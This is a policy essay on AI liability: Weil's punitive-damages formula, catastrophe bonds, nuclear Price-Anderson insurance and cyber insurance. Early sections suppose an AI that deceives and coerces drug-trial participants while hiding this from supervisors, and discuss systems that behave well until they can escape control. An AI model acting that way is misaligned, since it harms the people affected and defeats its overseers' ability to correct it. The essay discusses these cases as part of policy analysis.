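Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The system was clearly not doing what its makers wanted, and it was partly luck that a drug trial exposed the problem. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do something much worse.

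In the 2024 version, Weil supposes that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

An accident can have many victims, and some injuries reveal more about the risk of catastrophe than others. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

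S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. The fraction CP / CT gives each plaintiff a share of N in proportion to their loss.

The last fraction adjusts this share according to how closely the injury is connected to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1, and if they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

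Suppose the drug-trial system also makes billing errors, and that deception and billing errors each account for half of the expected compensable harm. Halving the deception would halve the risk of catastrophe, while halving the billing errors would reduce that risk by 10%. The elasticities are therefore 1 and 0.2, which average 0.6. If N is $2 billion, the deceived patients receive $2 billion × 0.5 × (1 / 0.6), or about $1.67 billion, and the people with wrong bills receive about $330 million. Without the adjustment, each group would get $1 billion.

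Weil prefers this to Hanson's formula because it ties damages to the amount of risk a company created. He told AXRP that Hanson's eight conditions seemed arbitrary, that it was unclear why they should all count equally, and that a court might struggle with a system that was only "sorta kinda self-improving". Hanson's formula is easier to apply, though, since a jury could decide whether an AI had stolen something without estimating the probability of human extinction.

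Neither Hanson nor Weil would necessarily give all the damages to the victims. Hanson later suggested paying part to a more diffuse group, and Weil's paper considers sending some to an AI safety fund. This would also avoid awarding someone hundreds of millions of dollars over a billing error.

Another complication is that almost no US state lets anyone sue for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. When someone dies in an accident, their estate can sue for what they suffered beforehand, such as pain and hospital bills, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. Quick, painless human extinction would leave no hospital bills and no grieving relatives, so applying these rules literally would make the damages zero. Weil doesn't think a court would do that, but he expects courts to undervalue deadly risks under these rules, and he wants legislatures to change them.

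### When the award exceeds the company's assets

These awards could be very large. For example, a developer might release a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, N is $80 billion. The system also has a 1% chance of a smaller accident causing $10 million of harm, so CT, the expected compensable harm, is $100,000. If that accident happens, the victims' actual losses are 100 times CT, and the formula gives punitive damages of 100 × $80 billion = $8 trillion.

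The award has to be this large because the developer will probably never have to pay it. A 1% chance of paying $8 trillion gives an expected liability of $80 billion, equal to the expected harm. But no AI developer has $8 trillion in assets, so the judgment-proof problem also arises in the lawsuits meant to solve it.

Suppose the developer owns $50 billion. Its expected loss is then 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, which is less than 1% of the harm it should take into account. That is still much more than the roughly $150,000 it would expect to lose without punitive damages, which consists of $100,000 for the smaller accident and $50,000 for the tiny chance of losing the whole company in the catastrophe.

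The developer would still have little financial incentive to reduce the risk of extinction. Halving that risk would cut the award from $8 trillion to $4 trillion, but the developer couldn't pay either amount. Halving the chance of the smaller accident, however, would save it $250 million.

Weil's example avoids such enormous numbers by ignoring the chance that no accident happens. The $2 billion in the drug-trial case is the whole expected cost of the catastrophe, but the developer pays it only if the trial goes wrong. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* contains the same ambiguity. It defines CT as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, on the grounds that a company would withdraw a system once it had misbehaved. In the illustration, this would reduce the award from $8 trillion to $80 billion. Some of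 the largest companies could pay that, but a 1% chance of paying $80 billion is an expected cost of only $800 million, so the developer would take account of only 1% of the risk.

Weil recognises that punitive damages can cover catastrophes only up to a certain size. He calculates that if there are 1,000 compensable near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable harm. If that maximum is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, or about a million deaths. Extinction is much harder to cover. At $10 million per life it would cost $80 quadrillion, so there would have to be 80,000 near misses for every extinction even if companies could pay $1 trillion each time, and 8 million if they could pay only $10 billion.

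### Whether small accidents would come first

These calculations assume that dangerous systems usually cause small accidents before large ones. Weil told AXRP that this is plausible because an AI might have narrow goals, think only about the near future, or try to take control before it is capable enough to succeed. The drug-trial system, for instance, might not care about getting caught, because by then the trial would be over. He also said that the accidents don't have to happen, as long as companies think they are likely enough to be worth preventing.

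Filan worried about systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system clever enough to cause a catastrophe might also be clever enough to avoid causing a lawsuit first. Weil replied that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer wouldn't know in advance which version it had built. But he accepted that some kinds of failure might come without near misses, and that liability would not be enough in those cases.

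If near misses turned out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring companies to get approval before release, as drug companies do. But it would be hard to know when to make this change, because several years without a near miss could mean either that AI systems are safe or that dangerous ones are waiting for a better opportunity. A government that relied on liability until it had evidence of the second possibility might get that evidence too late.

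### Removing the warning signs but not the danger

Punitive damages could encourage companies to eliminate small accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Weil described to AXRP the choices facing a company whose tests suggest that its new model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The cheapest option is a little extra training to stop the particular behaviour the testers noticed, which would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. The company could also retrain the model from an earlier stage, or wait for better ways to understand how it works. Weil wants the threat of damages to help employees who argue for waiting, but he said he was worried that a company that mainly fears lawsuits might choose the cheapest option.

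His formula does contain a defence. In the illustration, suppose the developer uses the cheap option to reduce the chance of the smaller accident from 1% to 0.5%. CT also halves, so the award doubles to $16 trillion. The developer is half as likely to pay the award, but the award is twice as large, so its expected punitive damages remain $80 billion. It can reduce them only by reducing the risk of extinction or eliminating compensable accidents.

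This approach works only if the court bases CT on the accidents that were likely when the company released the model. If the court uses the harm that actually happened, the award stays at $80 billion, and halving the chance of an accident halves the company's expected bill. The company must also be able to pay. If owing $8 trillion would bankrupt it, the prospect of owing $16 trillion doesn't deter it any further.

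The elasticity adjustment doesn't entirely solve the problem either, because its value depends on which precaution the jury has in mind, even when the injury is the same. Extra training might halve the deception in drug trials without affecting the risk of catastrophe, which would make the elasticity zero. Waiting for better tools might halve both, which would make it 1. If juries considered only the cheapest precaution, they could award the least in cases where companies were most tempted to hide the problem.

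A company might also avoid looking for danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, count such work as evidence of care, or use strict liability, under which a record of known dangers helps the plaintiff less. Weil's punitive damages would make strict liability less effective as a remedy for this problem, because N depends on what the company knew about the risk when it released the model. He partly addresses this by also counting what the company should have known.

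### How a jury would estimate the risk of extinction

Under Weil's proposal, jurors would have to decide how dangerous a reasonable person, with the information that the company had or should have had, would have thought one system was when the company released it. He doesn't expect them to settle the general debate about whether AI will destroy humanity. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he suggests that expert evaluators could divide the jurors' question into smaller ones. They would list ways in which the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that the system would do it if it could. If there was a 1% chance that a system could escape human control and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would try, the risk from that scenario would be one in a million. The sum of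 the risks would be a minimum, since the evaluators would probably miss some scenarios.

This makes the reasoning easier to examine, but the result still depends on someone's estimate of the risk. If one expert puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand and another at one in a billion, N is $80 trillion by the first estimate and $80 million by the second. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure and would let the jury choose from the range of reasonable estimates.

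Weil points out that a jury, unlike a regulator, can study how the system failed. That advantage applies here too, but his own rules limit it. Evaluators may use the accident to decide which scenarios to study, but they mustn't raise their risk estimates just because it happened, since the company couldn't have known it would. The regulator also has an easier question to answer in some cases, because it can require a company to protect its models from theft without deciding whether the risk of extinction is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

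He also told AXRP that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as their mistakes aren't biased in one direction. This would be right if companies could pay any award. Suppose half of juries would award $10 billion and the other half $90 billion, for an average of $50 billion. A company with $50 billion would pay $10 billion in half the cases and $50 billion in the rest, or $30 billion on average. Bankruptcy limits what it pays when an award is too high, but it still gets the full benefit when an award is too low.

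### Legal limits on punitive damages

US courts wouldn't currently allow most of these awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which Weil explained to AXRP as behaviour so bad that "even a normal unreasonable person wouldn't have done it". A developer that followed industry practice would rarely have behaved that badly. The constitutional right to due process also limits how large punitive damages can be relative to the victim's loss. Weil says courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples, though there are some precedents. The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation in his drug-trial example and 800,000 times the compensation in the extinction illustration.

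Weil thinks the requirement of malice or recklessness rests on a mistake about what punitive damages are for. Compensation alone deters too little when some victims never sue, whether or not the company meant any harm. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, had argued that punitive damages should make up for the missing lawsuits. Weil extends their argument to lawsuits that nobody could bring because a catastrophe had destroyed the courts or killed the plaintiffs.

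Weil greatly extends Polinsky and Shavell's idea. They were concerned with injuries that had happened but didn't lead to lawsuits, while Weil would charge companies for injuries that never happened. Many lawyers also see punitive damages as a way for society to condemn bad behaviour, and they might object to making a careful company pay billions of dollars. Weil acknowledged that courts hadn't followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice and were unlikely to follow his.

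He therefore puts more hope in legislation. A state could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute. Such a law might also reduce the constitutional problem, because due process is partly meant to give defendants fair warning of what they may have to pay. But when American legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. Weil replies that AI may create a demand for much more drastic measures, such as a ban on training larger models, and that making companies pay for their risks would then look moderate.

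Lawyers would also argue about foreseeability, since courts generally don't hold people responsible for harm they couldn't have foreseen. AI executives have publicly warned that their systems might get out of control, so a developer would struggle to claim that the general danger was unforeseeable, but it could still argue that nobody foresaw a specific harm, such as an AI coercing patients into a drug trial. Weil would like judges to consider only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, but he expects their decisions to vary.

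### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a smaller role, as a complement to regulation but not an adequate substitute. In May 2024, they wrote that if they had to choose between liability and regulation for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation. Until Congress acts, lawsuits can fill the gap. For example, if researchers carelessly let a model create a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines, the victims may already have a good negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect lawsuits to remain useful after regulation arrives, because technology may change faster than the rules and companies would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency.

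Weil replied in August 2024 that liability should be the centrepiece, with other policies to "plug the gaps". He proposed punitive damages to answer the objection that tort law can't deter harms larger than a company can pay for. He accepted a second objection, that courts develop the law too slowly, but said that legislators could announce the new liability rules before the first case, since companies are influenced by the expectation of having to pay.

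Weil's best argument is that a regulator can order companies to adopt existing precautions but can't easily order them to discover new ones. Strict liability gives companies a reason to keep looking, whereas under a negligence rule they can stop once they have done what courts consider reasonable.

But Weil's replies also remove one of liability's main attractions. Van der Merwe and colleagues value tort law as a gap-filler because much of it already applies to AI without a new statute. Weil's version would need legislation to require insurance and, in practice, to reform punitive damages. A Congress that could agree on this could presumably also agree on some safety standards. A legislature might therefore choose his plan instead of regulation, but the plan would not fill the gap if the legislature did nothing.

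Weil accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary for openly released models and for protecting AI systems from foreign governments' hackers. He would use subsidies and prizes to support safety research, because a company that makes a discovery can't capture all its benefits. He also concedes that liability would work poorly if the government took over AI development, since governments can often refuse to let people sue them and don't respond to financial losses as companies do. But he opposes regulation that replaces lawsuits, and told AXRP that any new safety law should state explicitly that it leaves tort liability intact.

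### Finding more money

Weil has kept to this position. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argued against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had defended as a way to prevent a patchwork of state liability rules. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk by Weil that had the same three parts as his original paper and still presented liability as the central pillar of AI governance.

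*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes covering harms that are too large for ordinary insurers with catastrophe bonds, which the insurance industry already uses for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and an AI developer would pay them a high rate of return. If a specified disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Because the money would be in the fund before the disaster, it would still be available if the developer went bankrupt.

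Reti and Weil would have independent assessors rate each company's safety, and companies with worse ratings would pay more, giving developers a reason to be careful. Both the bonds and the insurance requirement would therefore depend on someone being able to measure safety in advance. The payout would also need a clear trigger. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission, could trigger payment faster, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.

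Reti and Weil estimate in AI Frontiers that investors would want a return of 10% to 14% a year. If five leading developers each paid $10 million annually, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. At $10 million per death, $500 million would compensate for 50 deaths. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, less than the $10 billion Weil believed a conventional insurance policy could cover.

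Another proposal, described in Lawfare, would make frontier companies jointly responsible for catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay, giving each a reason to monitor the others. With five companies of equal size, up to five times as much money would be available. That might cover a disaster on the scale of a major hurricane, but not the $8 trillion in the extinction illustration.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers fees, which would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the research projects they considered most useful, and their contributions would determine how much public money each project received. Companies would start paying before anything went wrong, so the scheme wouldn't depend on near misses. But the government would have to set fees for a risk that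 nobody has been able to measure.

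## Capped liability and pooled insurance in nuclear power

The United States has used a mixture of these ideas for nuclear power since 1957. Reactor owners must buy insurance, and they now must also help pay for one another's accidents. For the first 25 years, the government was also committed to paying. In return, the law limits the industry's total liability.

In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under federal licences. A major accident seemed unlikely but could lead to claims far larger than the insurance then available would cover. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless it limited their liability. By pooling their money, insurers could offer $60 million of cover. The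 Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of public money and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices.

Congress later shifted the cost of compensation from taxpayers to the industry. A 1975 law required owners to contribute up to $5 million for each large reactor they owned if an accident happened at any plant. When the 80th such reactor was licensed in November 1982, these commitments totalled $400 million, private insurance covered another $160 million, and the government's share had fallen to zero. The cap was still $560 million, although inflation had cut its value by about 70%. Congress raised it sharply in 1988. Congress had originally intended the Act to protect a young industry for ten years, but in 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

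### Who pays after an accident

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current arrangement for large reactors.

| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | The plant's own insurance |
| $500 million to $15.5 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| $15.5 billion to $16.3 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
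| Above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money |

Every site must carry the $500 million policy, which costs an average of $1.5 million a year according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the policy, and it treats the $500 million as a total for the site's lifetime.

The payments from other owners are called retrospective premiums, because nobody pays them until an accident has happened. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners pay the remaining $9.5 billion, which is $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so full payment would take just over four years. The owner of the plant that failed would pay the same $100 million as the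 owner of a well-run plant.

The Act also channels claims to the operator. If a badly designed valve causes the accident, residents can claim from the power company without suing the valve's maker, and the operator's cover protects the maker too. This simplifies claims and spares insurers from covering the same accident several times, but it also means that a careless supplier faces little risk of having to compensate the residents.

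After a major accident, operators lose most of their legal defences if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which it can do when substantial radiation has escaped and caused substantial damage off the site. In the 1980s the thresholds for damage included five people dead or in hospital within 30 days, or $5 million of losses. Liability is then effectively strict, because claimants have to prove only their injury or damage, what it cost them, and that the escaped radioactive material caused it.

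Proving what caused an illness can still be impossible. Suppose an accident raises the share of local people who get cancer from 40% to 42%. About one in 21 of the cancers would be due to the accident, but no patient could show that radiation more likely than not had caused theirs. A presidential commission concluded in 1990 that existing law would reject many deserving claims of this kind. It considered paying people in proportion to the probability that the accident had made them ill. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but took no further action.

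After smaller accidents, courts may still have to decide how much care was enough. Most federal courts have used the NRC's limits on radiation doses, so an operator that keeps within the limits has met the standard of care. A minority have applied vaguer tests, such as whether doses were as low as the operator could reasonably achieve. The dose limits make cases more predictable and also harder for plaintiffs to win. The regulator thus supplied the standard that courts needed to judge negligence, and courts have no comparable number for a language model.

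The punitive damages Weil proposes would not fit this system. The Act bars punitive damages where the government would be paying, and courts disagree about whether the ban extends further.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The main test of the system came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend, and some families returned money. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses.

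The last lawsuit over the Three Mile Island accident ended in 2003, by which time insurers had paid about $71 million. Arceneaux and colleagues attribute $42 million of this to compensation and $29 million to expenses. Private insurance covered up to $140 million at the time of the accident, so no other reactor owner had to contribute. No American accident since then has exhausted the plant's own insurance either. The system has therefore shown that it can pay modest claims quickly, but nobody has ever collected a retrospective premium for damage to the public.

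The accident cost the plant's owner far more than it cost the neighbours. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and $973 million. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) recount in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the owner also arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity, and that state regulators stopped it from earning a return on the damaged plant.

In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima to release radioactive material. Japanese law did not cap the liability of the operator, TEPCO, but the company couldn't pay for all the damage, so the government gave it financial support. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Arceneaux and colleagues give a figure of more than $200 billion, which appears to include the clean-up. According to Earth Track, which monitors energy subsidies, one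 government loan was worth between $3.6 billion and $8 billion a year to TEPCO.

If three reactors at an American site failed in the same way, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest. The Act commits Congress to seeking full compensation for victims but doesn't say where the money would come from. So the state could end up paying in both countries, although unlimited liability exposed TEPCO's shareholders to larger losses.

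An accident at even a single reactor could cause damage exceeding the American liability cap. Power companies' own studies put the off-site economic cost of the worst accidents they considered at between $6 billion and $57 billion.

### What the cap is worth to the industry

A company saves money if the law lets it insure against $16 billion in accident damages instead of $50 billion. Economists have tried to estimate this saving, with little success.

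Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated that the liability cap saved $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised the cap to about $7 billion. They used the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, which suggested how much damage insurers expected in that range, and an NRC estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve to both to estimate the expected damage above the cap.

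In a comment on that article, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) objected that its calculations were based on a misreading of the insurance contracts. They kept the method, corrected the reading, and found that the original figures were four to ten times too high. That would reduce the $22 million to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

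Anthony Heyes later said that neither result was precise. In the magazine Regulation (2002), he wrote that the method assumes insurers know the true risk and have priced it correctly, when nobody knows it. He guessed that the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so his range is roughly $40 million to $2.4 billion per reactor per year. The low end is still above the $22 million estimate that he had helped to correct downwards.

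Some defenders of the Act deny that it subsidizes the industry. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that the industry has received no direct subsidy through the Act. It also quotes his argument that victims do better under the Act than under ordinary liability, because without the Act a power company would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets. Heyes replies that free insurance has value even if it never pays out, as it would for a driver who never crashes.

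Both arguments have some merit, because the Act affects compensation and deterrence differently. Suppose a company has one reactor, $10 billion in assets and $500 million of insurance. Under unlimited liability, victims of a huge accident could collect $10.5 billion. Under Price-Anderson they could collect $16.3 billion, but the company's own contribution would fall from $10 billion to about $166 million. The owner would also lose the reactor, as at Three Mile Island, but that loss doesn't grow with the damage to the neighbours.

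### Insurers, peers and inspectors

If liability gave reactor owners so little reason to prevent the worst accidents, the pressure to prevent them must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the insurers, the industry's own inspection body or the NRC.

Insurers send engineers to inspect each plant and adjust its premium according to its safety rating. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with the industry's private safety index. This suggests that the ratings reflected real differences in safety, but it doesn't show that the insurers found anything other inspectors had missed.

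The financial incentive was also small. According to Dubin and Rothwell, the average premium in 1987 was about $800,000 a year, and insurers could cut it by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30% depending on the plant's safety. The best and worst ratings therefore differed by about $400,000 a year. Replacing the output of a closed 850-megawatt reactor cost about $1.4 million a day, so seven hours of lost production would cost the owner about as much as a year at the worst rating instead of the best. Advice from the insurers' engineers may have mattered more than the premium adjustments.

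Trout offers better evidence that insurers understood the danger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. But this inference shares the weakness Heyes identified in the subsidy estimates, because premiums also cover administration and a margin for caution, and insurers later refunded part of them. Dubin and Rothwell noticed a similar gap and couldn't tell whether insurers thought reactors were more dangerous than the NRC did or simply had high costs.

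Retrospective premiums could have given owners a stronger incentive to improve safety if careless owners had paid more. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required some safety systems, such as a computer display that helps operators understand an emergency, without setting a deadline for installing them. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how long an owner would wait to install such a system. With a premium of $5 million for everyone, the owner waited 3.8 years. Raising the premium to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.6 years. With a 30% discount on the $65 million for installing the system, the owner waited less than 1.7 years. These results come from a model with many assumed numbers, not from observations of real plants. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million but kept it the same for all owners.

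Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. It sends experienced operators to inspect plants and shares what they learn. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, credits Price-Anderson with INPO's creation, arguing that once owners realised they were insuring one another, they had a reason to police one another. This is doubtful given how little money was at stake. The most an owner could then owe for someone else's accident was $5 million per reactor, less than the cost of four days' replacement power at the 1987 rate. Owners had more to fear from the possibility that another accident might turn the public against every reactor.

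INPO had real power over its members. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that commentators found it very effective, and describes a case in which a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored its warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, which led to both executives' dismissal. The companies' own property insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO's authority therefore came partly from an insurer that could refuse coverage and a regulator that could close a plant. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, its co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

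The NRC could make safety measures compulsory for everyone, which neither insurers nor INPO could do alone. It ordered changes after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But Three Mile Island was federally licensed when its accident happened, and owners kept some freedom over how and when to comply with the NRC's orders. In a Canadian court case about a similar liability cap, the economist Ralph Winter cited an internal memo as evidence that the power company Ontario Hydro weighed the cost of extra safety and looked for alternatives, even under regulation. Heyes, who was sceptical of regulators, concluded that capping liability leaves them with nearly all the work of preventing corner-cutting.

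The credit for safer plants probably can't be divided among regulation, insurance and INPO. The 1979 accident led to new federal rules, new insurance requirements and INPO at about the same time, so comparing plants before and after it can't separate their effects. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits the power companies, the NRC and INPO together for two decades of improvement.

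*Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market institute AIER, proposes leaving both insurance and safety to the market. American experience can't show whether that would work, because commercial reactors have needed federal licences from the start. It also isn't a good example of the balanced combination of liability and regulation in Shavell's model, because the cap made liability very weak for the largest accidents.

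### From reactors to AI models

Trout proposes a similar bargain for AI developers. They would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to insure against them, perhaps through a mutual insurer they owned together. Nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the developers' total liability. He suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would lead companies to reduce their activity rather than take more care. He doesn't claim that the scheme could replace regulation.

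Parts of the nuclear regime would transfer easily to AI. Frontier developers, like reactor owners, are few, and if a rule waived their defences, courts would not have to decide what counts as careful AI development.

But a large pool is harder to fill with few companies. Five developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion to match the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums, or $40 billion each to create a $200 billion pool. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the reactor owners they studied could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year, and those were mostly established companies selling something everyone needs. An AI catastrophe might cause investors to abandon all five developers just when they had to pay.

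Nuclear insurers also know roughly what they are insuring. A reactor holds a limited amount of fuel and stays in one place. Engineers can trace how a failed pump might lead to a release and estimate where the wind would carry it. Their probabilities may be badly wrong, but physics puts some limit on the damage. *Catastrophic Liability* considers civil nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but no regulator could recall every copy of a stolen or published model, which can run on other people's computers in any number of countries.

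Capped liability and pooled insurance also require a definition of which accidents count. American courts disagree about whether a "nuclear incident" has to happen at a licensed site, even though instruments can measure radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity need. Possible criteria, according to Trout, include the size of the loss, particular technical failures and damage to critical infrastructure. An event that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe would be especially hard to identify.

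Deciding which companies must join the pool would also be difficult. Price-Anderson uses electrical capacity, exempting reactors below 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums. Under the rules in early 2025, a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would have needed only one policy of at most $74 million, with the government paying for further damage up to $560 million. The obvious equivalent for AI, the computing power used in training, would be open to Weil's objection that models of the same size aren't equally dangerous.

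Channelling every claim to the developer might also make deployers careless. A reactor's operator controls the plant, but an AI developer may have thousands of business customers who decide what its model can access. If a water company let a model control its pumps without human supervision, and only the developer could be sued, the company would have less reason to add a safeguard. Trout argues that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That is reasonable for a model that escapes everyone's control, but not when the harm results from a customer's decision to connect the model to the wrong machine.

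Reactor owners also had reason to be careful because an accident could destroy their own plant, a risk AI developers mostly do not face. The meltdown at Three Mile Island destroyed the owner's reactor, and the clean-up alone cost more than 20 times as much as compensating the public. A developer whose model helped someone attack a hospital would still have its data centres and the model. It might lose customers, but a cap on its liability would remove a larger share of its incentive to prevent the attack than Price-Anderson did for reactor owners.

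## Cyber insurance as a precedent for insurers setting standards

Cyber insurance is a better test than nuclear insurance of whether insurers can develop new safety standards, because a federal agency was already licensing reactors when insurers began to cover them. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the insurance law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers largely failed to develop such standards, and that AI insurers will probably fail too.

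Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and other computer failures. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to get more companies to buy it. Officials wanted this because they thought a bigger market would make computers more secure, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). By 2020, at least four million American firms had cyber insurance, twice as many as four years earlier.

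### How insurers were supposed to help

An insurer that pays claims for thousands of computer break-ins should learn which precautions would have stopped them. It can then refuse to cover companies without those precautions, or charge them more. Fire insurers do this with sprinklers, and *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* predicted in 2006 that cyber insurers would do the same. Most policies last a year, so insurers could update their requirements much faster than Congress could change a law.

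The theory depends on insurers adjusting their prices to each customer's precautions. Suppose a $50,000 security upgrade would reduce a company's expected losses from hacking by $80,000 a year. An uninsured company has good reason to buy it. But if an insurer pays for all the losses and bases its premium on the company's revenue, the company spends $50,000 and saves nothing. The insurer can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $80,000, provided it can tell that the upgrade works and that the company has installed it.

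Economic theory doesn't guarantee that cyber insurance will improve security. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites several models in which insurance makes computer networks less secure, and a later one in which it makes them more secure if customers perceive risks in a particular way.

### Weak liability for bad security

Lawsuits created the demand for cyber insurance. In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Customers who learned that hackers had taken their information could then sue. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute found that breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

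But *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits, and notes that many of those lawsuits settle before the company has to hand over documents. Lawsuits are also less common after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. After these attacks, the insurer mostly pays for the company's own losses. Software makers also had little to fear from lawsuits, because negligence claims over software are hard to bring.

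Cyber insurance is therefore an imperfect test of Weil's proposal. He could reasonably reply that nobody made companies strictly liable for bad security, so we have only seen what insurers do when liability is weak. But Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers could not find out enough about their customers, which would be a problem even if liability were much stronger.

### Pricing by questionnaire

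Cyber insurers started with very little information about attacks. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so the earliest policies covered little besides those breaches. As insurers collected their own claims data, attackers changed their methods, which made the data less useful. An unexpected rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

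Insurers also struggled to judge how secure a customer was. They mostly relied on long questionnaires. These asked, for example, whether the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A company could truthfully answer yes while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Insurers would have learned more by inspecting its systems, but they worried about losing customers to less intrusive competitors. Most set premiums by revenue and industry, so companies often didn't get a discount for better security.

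### Investigations without reports

The threat of lawsuits also made it harder for insurers to learn from cyberattacks. Woods and colleagues, including Schwarcz and Wolff, based their research on 69 interviews with investigators, insurers, lawyers and others. When an insured company discovers an attack, it calls a hotline that usually connects it to a law firm. The lawyers typically have investigators work under their direction, because a court is then less likely to make the company share the investigators' findings with people suing it.

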